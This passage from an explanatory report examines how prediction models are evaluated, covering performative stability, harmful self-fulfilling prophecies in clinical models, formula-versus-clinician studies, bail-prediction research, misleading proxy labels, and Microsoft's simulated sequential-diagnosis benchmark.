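The stable model is not optimal, however. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where a default counts as 1 and repayment as 0. The stable model has an average loss of 0.1875. Predicting a default risk of 83.3% lowers the loss to 0.1833, although only 76.7% of borrowers then default. The loss falls because the exaggerated prediction pushes more people into default, and outcomes that are closer to certain are easier to predict.

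The optimal model is therefore best only as measured by the chosen loss. Borrowers in this example would do better if the bank predicted 0%, because that prediction, though very inaccurate, would lower the default rate to 60%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) points out that a loss can reward good outcomes instead of accurate forecasts.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with no flat stretches) and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the cases. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never reach one. Stable and optimal models are close together under similar conditions, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that they need not be in general.

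Perdomo constructs an extreme case in which an event's probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more will be right on average and almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a certain probability happen about that often. But the event then happens about half the time, and the squared error of 0.25 is about the worst any forecast could produce. A forecast of 0% would have made the event happen 1% of the time, for a squared error of 0.01.

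A hospital can check whether its model is stable using data the model has already produced. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to establish that the model is optimal, the hospital would have to know what the outcomes would have been under every alternative.

### The theorem on harmful self-fulfilling prophecies

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to a single deployment of a medical model. In its hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to spare dying patients the side effects of needless radiotherapy. It predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows and treats only the patients with good prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients radiotherapy would have helped. They die sooner, which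 makes the predictions look correct. Doctors do use predictions this way. The paper cites the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor prognosis.

In a numerical version, doctors at first treat everyone in two groups of 100 patients, and 80% of the first group and 50% of the second survive. The model correctly predicts that the second group is less likely to survive, so doctors stop treating that group, and its survival rate falls to 20%.

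| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| First group: survived / died | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 |
| Second group: survived / died | 50 / 50 | 20 / 80 |
| Total deaths | 70 | 100 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.80 |

To calculate the AUROC, pair every survivor with every patient who died, and count ties as half. Before the model there are 130 × 70 = 9,100 such pairs. The survivor ranks higher in the 80 × 50 = 4,000 pairs that match a survivor from the first group with a death from the second. Patients from the same group tie, which happens in 80 × 20 + 50 × 50 = 4,100 pairs:

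(4,000 + 4,100/2) / 9,100 ≈ 0.66

With the model there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, and the same calculation gives

(6,400 + 3,200/2) / 10,000 = 0.80

The model now ranks patients better because 30 more of them have died.

The theorem covers models that predict a yes-or-no outcome Y from a single yes-or-no feature X. Doctors give a treatment only to patients whose predicted probability of Y is above a threshold. Y may be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. A model is "self-fulfilling" if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and "harmful" if some group has worse outcomes than before. The theorem has three assumptions:

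- Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- With the model, they treat one group and not the other.
- The two groups make up the same shares of patients before and after.

Under these assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a non-trivial set of models is both harmful and self-fulfilling. A model is harmful exactly when it leads doctors to withdraw a treatment that was helping a group, or to give a group a treatment that hurts it. If both groups also include some patients with outcome Y and some without, a model is certain to be self-fulfilling when the treatment doesn't make Y less likely in either group, and certain not to be when it makes Y less likely in both.

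If a treatment improves survival in both groups and doctors used to give it to everyone, any model that makes them withhold it from one group is both harmful and self-fulfilling. This is true no matter how well the model predicted outcomes before deployment.

The reasoning behind the theorem is that only one group's treatment changes. A higher AUROC means that the gap between the groups has widened, either because the group with better outcomes improved or because the other got worse. The earlier treatment policy determines which:

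| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes the reverse of the numerical example. Suppose doctors had treated no one, and 20% of the first group and 80% of the second died. Doctors now treat the second group because of its high risk, and its death rate falls to 50%. Thirty more people live, but the AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.66. If a hospital withdrew the model because of its lower score, the death rate would rise again.

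In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that models could be harmful and self-fulfilling even when treatment effects were not extreme. The AUROC of some of these models rose by more than 0.1. The experiments show that such cases are plausible, but not how often they occur in hospitals.

A second theorem concerns calibration. If a model is calibrated on past data and leads doctors to treat the groups differently, it stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment policy has not changed or the treatment has no effect. Calibration before deployment means that the prediction for each group equals its old outcome rate, and calibration afterwards means that the same prediction equals the new rate. If both hold, the two rates are equal, so the model has not changed either group's average outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such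 a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

### Data that would expose the harm

In the numerical example, the hospital could discover the harm by comparing each group's survival and treatment rates before and after deployment. The second group's survival fell from 50% to 20% as its treatment rate fell from 100% to zero. A calibration check would also help, since the model predicted 50% survival for that group and only 20% survived.

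Retraining would remove that warning. The new model would predict 20% survival for the second group, doctors would continue to withhold treatment, and 20% would survive. The model would be calibrated and performatively stable. The new records would contain no treated patients from the second group, so nobody could use them to learn that treatment works.

Comparisons over time can mislead, because other treatments or policies may have changed in the same period. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, and compares their patients' outcomes. In the example, mortality in such a trial would be about 50% with the model and 35% without it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes another option, which is to withhold the model's recommendations for some patients so that their outcomes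 show what happens without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators' guidance for centring its monitoring plans on predictive performance.

Hospitals that haven't run a trial need detailed records to work out what effect a model had. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates four steps: whether the model's recommendation entered the decision, what the clinician decided, what treatment the patient received and what happened next. If a patient received the recommended treatment, the clinician may have followed the model or may have chosen the same treatment without looking at the recommendation.

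Even knowing how often clinicians follow the model is not enough to determine how many deaths it causes. Suppose treatment would save 30 of the 100 patients in the second group and make no difference to the other 70, and doctors follow the model for half of the 100 and override it for the rest. The model causes no deaths if doctors override it for all 30 patients whom treatment would save, and 30 deaths if they override it for none of them.

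### Deployments the theorem does not cover

The theorem's first assumption excludes much of ordinary medicine, where doctors already treat some patients and not others. Outcomes in both groups can then change at once, and a rise in AUROC no longer shows whether the model helped. Suppose doctors used to treat a random half of each group and now treat all of the first group and none of the second. Survival in the second group is again 50% with treatment and 20% without, and in the first group it is 80% with treatment. The AUROC rises to 0.80 whatever the survival rate of untreated patients in the first group. If that rate is 60%, the change causes five more deaths, and if it is 40%, it prevents five.

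The theorem also does not cover models with many or continuous inputs, doctors who weigh a prediction instead of applying a threshold, or harm to a subgroup that the model's inputs do not identify. Self-fulfilling models can still occur when treatment helps one group and hurts the other, but the theorem gives no general condition for when they must. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend their table of AUROC changes only for looking back at models that hospitals deployed without proper evaluation, not for monitoring new ones.

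Diagnostic software, such as that used in mammography, checks for a disease that is already present or absent, whereas a sepsis alert may predict an illness that treatment can still prevent. The treatment that follows a scan reading can't make the reading true, but the reading can still lead to the wrong treatment.

Because of this difference, researchers can learn something about an updated diagnostic model without a new trial. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use data from a trial of an earlier model to calculate upper and lower limits on the average outcome under the new one. They assume that predictions do not affect the true answer and that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. In five simulations of bail decisions, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to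 1, the limits were between 0.12 and 0.45 apart and always contained the true value. Neither assumption would be safe for the radiotherapy model, because a prediction that a patient will die can cause the death if the patient is denied treatment as a result.

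## Comparisons with past human decisions

Researchers can easily compare a model with experts by using cases the experts have already decided. They give the model the facts on record at the time, then check both sets of predictions against what happened. These studies are the best evidence for fixed outcome measures, because simple formulas have matched or beaten experts in almost every field where anyone has tried them. But past records contain only some outcomes, often for only some people, which can make a model look better than it is.

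### Formulas against clinicians

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable for each offender. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

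In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts informally, with statistical or "mechanical" prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them. The rule did at least as well as the experts in every study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). Meehl had originally scored one study for the experts, but a later correction made it a tie.

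Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia is an extreme example. Psychiatrists predicted how much each patient would improve, and Wittman made the same prediction with a 30-item scale. The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%, based on combining the results that Grove and Meehl list for each level of improvement. Many of the scale's items were impressions that psychiatrists routinely form, which suggests that the scale's advantage came from how it combined them.

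*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies on human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' predictions. Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same project covers 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. Mechanical prediction was clearly better than the experts in 64 of them, about equal in another 64, and clearly worse in 8. "Clearly better" meant a difference such as 60% of predictions right against 50%.

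If anything, the comparison gave the experts an advantage, because in most of the studies they had all the information the rule used and more, and they never had less. Their training and experience made little difference to the result, and the eight studies in which they did better than the rule had no obvious feature in common. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

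Grove and Meehl argue that formulas can beat experts because experts give the facts imperfect weights and apply them inconsistently. Even a formula with mediocre weights can do better by using the same weights every time.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should ignore the formula. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a researcher then learns that the professor has a broken leg and is in a hip cast. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare, but this one means the professor won't go.

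Experts often argue that their own cases contain facts like this. Grove and Meehl reply that experts' overrides of a formula can't usually be right more often than wrong, because experts would then be more accurate than the formula overall, and they seldom are. Suppose an expert sees a formula's predictions for 100 yes-or-no outcomes, accepts 80 and overrides 20. The two are equally accurate on the 80, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20. If the expert were right on 12 of those, the expert would make four more correct predictions than the formula.

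A broken leg is an unusual case because anyone can see the cast and nobody disputes what the injury prevents. A parole board that senses a change of heart in a prisoner cannot be sure that the change is real or that it will prevent another crime.

Grove and Meehl point out a gap in their own argument. Some disagreements with a formula are deliberate overrides, but others arise because the expert weighed the same facts inconsistently. Of the 20 disagreements, 5 might be deliberate overrides for real broken legs, and 15 might be inconsistencies, of which the expert gets 5 right. The expert would then tie with the formula overall, even if every deliberate override was correct. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

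What the predictions were for also matters. A correct diagnosis is most of what a patient wants from a diagnostician, but an employer wants many things from a new employee and sees outcomes only for the people it hired. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, say that the early comparisons largely ignored missing outcomes and, to a lesser degree, goals other than the one predicted. Their study is the most thorough attempt to deal with both.

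### The New York bail study

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study this decision because the law requires judges to base it on a prediction. In New York, judges may consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court, so the outcome measure can closely match the legal goal.

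The study covers 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and 15% of those released missed a court date. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict failure to appear from each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. They call this outcome "crime" for convenience, so their headline figures for crime reduction in New York refer to missed court dates.

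The model's AUROC was 0.707 among released defendants. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model could improve on the judges, because even a very accurate model wouldn't help judges who already ranked defendants perfectly, and even a poor one would help judges who released people at random.

A better comparison has to account for selective labels, which arise when past decisions determine whose outcomes are known. For example, nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine judges who notice gang tattoos, which the records omit, and jail every young defendant who has one. Outcomes would then be known only for young defendants without tattoos, and a model trained on them would underestimate the danger of releasing all young defendants.

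Selective labels affect only one of the two ways a model could change a judge's decision. If the model would jail someone whom the judge released, the records show what that person did. The outcome is missing only when the model would release someone whom the judge jailed.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore began with a comparison in which the model could only jail more defendants. In New York, cases go to whichever judge is working at the time, so judges in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. Kleinberg and colleagues used the model to choose additional defendants to jail from among those the most lenient judges had released. Because all of these defendants had been released, the outcome for each was known.

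| Compared with the most lenient judges | Extra defendants jailed | Reduction in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Next most lenient judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Model, jailing as many people | 6.6 points | 20.1% |
| Model, with the same reduction | 2.8 points | 9.9% |

The stricter judges could have drawn all the additional defendants they jailed from the riskiest 12%. Only a third came from that group, and the rest were spread across all lower levels of risk.

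This comparison would overstate the model's advantage if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangers that the records omit. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a separate model on defendants released by the lenient judges and used it to predict how defendants released by stricter judges would behave. If the lenient judges had this skill, the predictions should have been too optimistic, but they were accurate on average.

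The main results come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model ranks all defendants and judges follow it in every case. Some people whom judges had jailed would then be released, and Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that they would behave like released defendants with similar records. The published version (2018) reports up to 24.7% less crime with no change in the jailing rate, or up to 41.9% fewer people jailed with no increase in crime. For every 1,000 defendants, that is about 28 fewer who miss court, or about 110 fewer in jail.

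They also tested how much these results depend on that assumption. In the worst case, everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court if released. The model would then still reduce missed court dates by roughly 14% (58% of the original reduction) or the number of people in jail by roughly 19% (44% of the original reduction).

Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large US counties, this time counting either a missed court date or a new arrest as crime. The simulated gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people jailed. All these figures depend on judges following the model completely, and past records cannot show that they would.

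### Which omitted payoffs the bail study tested

A model that gets more defendants to court could still do harm if it worsens something else that matters. Kleinberg and colleagues tested two ways this could happen.

The first was that judges care more about violence than about missed court dates. In the simulation, ranking defendants only by their risk of missing court also reduced new arrests by 11%, and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13%, because defendants likely to miss court were also more likely to commit other offences. A model trained on those three crimes instead would have cut arrests for them by 57% at the same jailing rate, and still done better than the judges on missed court dates. Violent crime fell with either outcome measure, but the choice of measure greatly affected the size of the reduction.

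The second concern was that the model might jail more Black and Hispanic defendants. Minority groups made up 88.9% of people jailed under the judges' decisions and 90.1% under the unconstrained model. Kleinberg and colleagues set limits on how many defendants from each group the model could jail. Within those limits, the model could match the judges' racial mix with almost no loss in crime reduction. It could also lower the minority share while still reducing crime more than the judges did.

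These tests are reassuring, but both rely on imperfect measures. Arrests are only a proxy for crimes, and the racial mix of a jail doesn't show how often the model would needlessly jail people from each group.

Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on defendants' jobs or families, so they could not test whether judges released some people to protect these. The simulation counts every person in jail equally, but jail is much more harmful for defendants who would lose a job or leave young children without a carer. If judges released risky defendants for such reasons, the comparison would count those decisions as errors.

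As indirect evidence, Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave bail guidelines based on predictions to a random half of 16 judges. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already balancing all their goals well would have ignored the new advice.

Another explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if it followed official advice. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and Albright found the results consistent with this explanation. If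 it is correct, judges may follow advice that neglects defendants' families even if they care about those families.

Whether this matters depends partly on who sets the intended goal. New York's judges may consider a defendant's job or family only as evidence about the risk of missing court. A judge who releases a risky defendant out of sympathy for the defendant's children breaks that rule, even if the decision is humane. But the people affected by bail decisions may reasonably want those decisions to serve goals beyond the one the law sets.

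Kleinberg and colleagues are careful not to extend their conclusion to sentencing, where judges also consider retribution, deterrence and remorse. Even if a model predicts new offences better than judges do, it may not pass better sentences.

### Judges who can override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did with a model's advice, which the bail study could not show. A simple points system rated each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and judges could override it. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

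The outcome was misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge would not look worse just for being more lenient. To fill in the missing outcomes, they plotted the judges' misconduct rates against the share of defendants each judge released, for each cut-off on the risk scale, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone.

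They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, although this estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points.

Judges released about 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that this rate would fall to 14.7% if judges released everyone. The number of defendants who committed misconduct would still rise, from about 13.2 to 14.7 in every 100, because more people would be released. Releasing everyone would also keep about 17 more people in every 100 out of jail.

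The study also partly answers Grove and Meehl's question about broken legs. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so some people can improve on a formula by overriding it. Better and worse judges overrode it about equally often and used the recorded facts similarly, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

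Judges' experience, sex and politics did not predict who would do well. Only a background in law enforcement did, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the better group. A court could not easily identify the judges worth trusting without first measuring their results.

Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the judges were pursuing other goals. They repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and then weighting each offence by its estimated cost to society. With the weighted measure, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. About a third of judges treated white and non-white defendants more equally than the algorithm did, but these tended to be the more accurate judges,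 so fairness does not explain the others' poor results.

As in New York, these tests do not directly measure whether judges were sparing parents or people with jobs. But after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less accurate judges released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next, which is hard to explain by any worthy goal. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over four shifts, while the more accurate judges' rate barely changed.

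### Two proxies that misled

In bail, the outcome measure was close to the legal goal, and predicting it better also reduced other harms. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a healthcare system in 2019 that used predicted costs to choose patients for extra care. In that system, the outcome measure caused the harm.

Suppose that a model predicts costs perfectly, and that each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a white patient's yearly costs but only $1,600 to a Black patient's, because the Black patient has less access to care. If the programme admits anyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000, a white patient qualifies with five conditions and a Black patient needs seven. Better cost prediction would not remove this difference.

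Obermeyer and colleagues found from health records that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. They then kept the same data but changed the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. When they trained a model on the number of active chronic conditions instead of costs, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk 3% rose from about 14% to 27%. Working with the developer, they also tried a label that combined health and costs, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

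Child-protection agencies whose hotline models predict foster placement have a harder problem, because many children in danger are never placed in care. Suppose all 100 children in one group of families are in danger, and social workers can protect 80 at home but must place the other 20 in care. A perfect model gives this group a score of 20%. It ranks the group below another in which 30 of 100 children enter care and the other 70 are safe, although the first group has more than three times as many children who need help.

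Foster placement also differs from healthcare costs because it records a decision by the child-protection system itself. If officials have been too quick to remove children from certain families in the past, the model will learn to rate those families as high-risk. It will score well against past records because those records contain the same mistake. Selective labels add to the difficulty, because an agency usually doesn't find out whether a child needed protection if it never investigated the family.

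Researchers cannot fix this by choosing a better variable from the same database, as they could with chronic conditions, because nobody records a child's true risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using call workers' decisions as the label in cases where the workers would consistently agree, and recorded outcomes elsewhere. The combined label captures some of the needs that foster placement leaves out, but also any prejudice that the workers share.

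### Do human decisions fail the same test?

Experts care about goals that no outcome measure includes, but they don't necessarily serve those goals well. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reviews evidence that judges' decisions vary for reasons nobody would defend. After unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team, judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer, and the effect was larger among judges who had graduated from the university. In New Jersey, judges' predictions of which defendants would reoffend had a correlation of only about 0.2 with actual reoffending over the next 20 years.

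Kleinberg and colleagues found similar signs of inconsistency in New York. They trained a second model, the "predicted judge", to predict the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. When it chose additional people to jail from among those the most lenient judges had released, missed court dates fell by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% when real judges jailed the same number. The model was not trained on who missed court, so its advantage came from applying the judges' usual pattern more consistently. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that other influences on the judges, such as their mood or the defendant's appearance, are mostly noise.

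That conclusion holds for predicting missed court dates. But a judge might sometimes release a risky defendant because of a sick child whom the records don't mention. The predicted judge would leave out this mercy along with the effects of bad moods, and would score better for it, so the experiment can't be used to distinguish the two.

Unstated human goals are also hard to audit. A hospital can look up which outcome a model predicts, but a judge may not know why one defendant seemed more trustworthy than another. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that some criminal justice algorithms were no more accurate than judges and that others did harm. They blame poor design, including outcomes that poorly represent judges' goals, and argue, "It is easier to improve fragile algorithms than fallible decision-makers."

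The strongest point in favour of human decisions may be that different people make different mistakes. Suppose a city has 60 judges, and each has a 10% chance of holding a false belief that leads to 100 needless jailings a year. On average the city will have 600 needless jailings a year. If the judges form their beliefs independently, the chance of 1,200 or more is under 2%. If one model makes all the decisions instead, with the same 10% chance of making the same mistake, the average is still 600, but the city will have either no needless jailings or 6,000.

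Judges' mistakes tend to be correlated. In New York, lenient and strict judges seemed to rank defendants in much the same order and differed mainly in how many they jailed. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite an estimate that racial discrimination accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between Black and white defendants' release rates. A prejudice that most judges share affects thousands of cases, much as a badly chosen label does, but the label is easier to correct because a developer can change it for every future case at once.

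Variety among human decision makers also lets researchers discover mistakes. Both bail studies needed lenient judges who had released defendants whom other judges would have jailed. If a city let one model make every release decision with one cut-off, every defendant above it would be jailed, and researchers could never learn from the city's new records that some of them would have come back to court.

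## Tests on simulated cases and set tasks

Past records can't show what would have happened if an expert had decided differently. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers and giving the cases to both a model and human experts. They can then grade every answer, and a wrong one harms nobody. But they have to decide what the cases contain, what the experts may consult and what counts as a good answer, and these choices can change the size of the model's lead.

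In a study that *Science* published on 22 October 2026, Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases and general physicians 36%, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). An earlier version of the research, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), reported 80% for the system and 20% for physicians.

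### How the simulated patients worked

Many tests of medical AI use multiple-choice questions or give the model a complete summary of the case. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters that no patient had ever arrived with a neat summary (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). Microsoft's researchers therefore built a test in which doctors and models have to find the information themselves.

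Nori and colleagues turned 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses them because they are difficult and instructive, into simulations. Each simulation opens with a few sentences about the patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

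A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file. It gives a test result only to someone who orders that test, and it rejects vague requests. In pilot studies, people and models often ordered tests that the real patient never had. A reply that the result was not available could reveal that they were on the wrong track, so the researchers changed the Gatekeeper to invent realistic results for such tests that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and judged that none gave away the diagnosis.

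Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. The primary outcome is the share of cases that score 4 or 5, meaning the patient's treatment would be largely the same under either diagnosis. The Judge runs on o3, the OpenAI model also used for the orchestrator's main results, so it might have favoured answers that resembled its own. To check, Microsoft's in-house physicians graded 112 diagnoses, half from the orchestrator and half from doctors. They disagreed with the Judge on only five, and in four of those they considered the Judge too strict.

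The orchestrator is one language model playing five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

### What the doctors were allowed to use

The 2025 study compared the orchestrator with 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, who had a median of 12 years' experience. The doctors could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because Nori and colleagues were concerned that they could find the published cases online, along with the answers. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that such artificial conditions remove the complexity of real practice. The ban also meant that the 20% figure measured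 what doctors could do from memory, though patients don't need them to work that way.

The physicians in the *Science* study could use textbooks and the internet, Reuters reports. Yesil (2026) reports in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* that the physicians' accuracy ranged from 22% to 36%, and Fox News gives the 36% figure for those with reference materials. At 36%, they trailed the system by 47 percentage points, compared with 60 in the earlier version, so fairer conditions for the doctors seem to have narrowed the gap but left most of it.

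Time may also have affected the doctors' results. Nori and colleagues set no time limit, but they asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible. The doctors averaged 11.8 minutes per case, and the journal had picked the cases to be hard.

All 21 doctors were generalists, and 17 worked in primary care. A primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would normally refer the patient to a cancer specialist for the exact diagnosis. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. The answer depends on what the system would replace. The comparison with a lone generalist is realistic for a remote clinic with one doctor and no specialists nearby, but for a large city hospital it probably overstates how useful the system would be.

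Even so, the system's lead in the 2025 study was not luck. The doctors gave 764 diagnoses across 56 cases. If all their answers to each case are counted as one, the 60-point gap is still about eight standard errors. The best doctor scored 41%, about half the system's score.

The system probably hadn't memorised the answers. It did about as well on the 56 most recent cases as on the other 248, and most of those 56 appeared after the models' training data ended. The developers also kept the 56 cases hidden until they had finished designing the orchestrator, so they could not have tailored its design to them.

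### What counts as a correct diagnosis

The primary outcome doesn't use all the information in the Judge's scores. It counts scores of 3 and 1 both as wrong, although a 3 means the diagnosis is in the right general category but has a major error, and a 1 means following it would probably lead to harmful care.

Suppose one doctor always gets a 3. This doctor names the right type of disease every time, which is often enough to send the patient to the right specialist. A second doctor gets a 5 on one case in five and a 1 on the rest:

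| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 5 | 0% | 20% |
| Score of 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Score of 1 | 0% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 0% | 20% |

The second doctor is more accurate, but most patients would be safer with the first. Researchers could detect a difference like this by reporting how often the doctors and the model each scored 1 or 2. The doctors might do better on this measure, since they may be vague where the model is confidently wrong, or the model might also make fewer dangerous mistakes.

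A score for the final diagnosis also leaves out much of the reasoning that leads to it. Doctors first make a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The list matters because the most likely condition may not be the most urgent. Heartburn may be the best explanation of a patient's chest pain, but a doctor who does not also consider a heart attack may send home a patient who then dies of one.

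In a study published in April 2026, Arya Rao and colleagues found that language models were highly accurate on final diagnoses but worse at differential diagnosis, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). That month, Michigan Public's report on the emergency-room study by Brodeur and colleagues described differential diagnosis as a weakness of earlier models. Both reports may be right, since models could have improved at differential diagnosis and still be better at naming a final diagnosis.

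Rao and colleagues' primary outcome combined five areas of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests. They measured each by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and calculated the area of the polygon that the five results form on a chart. If the chart has five equally spaced spokes and the results are a, b, c, d and e in order around it, the area as a share of the maximum is

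(ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

A combined score like this prevents a model from winning on final diagnoses alone, but the winner can depend on the order in which the researchers arrange the chart's spokes, which has nothing to do with patients. Suppose one model gets 0.8 in each of five areas, and another gets 1 in three areas and 0.5 in two. Both average 0.8. The first model's polygon score is 0.64. The second model scores 0.65 if its two weak areas are next to each other on the chart and 0.60 if they are not.

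### Accuracy and the cost of tests

A doctor could raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by ordering every available test. To discourage this, Nori and colleagues also recorded what each diagnosis would cost, using $300 per doctor's visit and one large American health system's prices for tests. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| | Accuracy | Cost per patient | Cost per correct diagnosis |
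|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 | $14,900 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | $10,000 |
| Orchestrator with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | $3,000 |
| Orchestrator without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | $5,800 |
| Several orchestrator panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |

The doctors' figures come from the 56 recent cases and the models' from all 304. The models tended to do better on the 56, so the difference in cases does not explain their lead over the doctors.

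Microsoft's orchestrator added little to o3's accuracy. Without a budget, the gain was 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Yesil likewise attributes most of the system's performance to the underlying models. But the orchestrator cut the cost of o3's tests by 40% without a budget and by about 70% with one.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The orchestrator asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right answer for $795.

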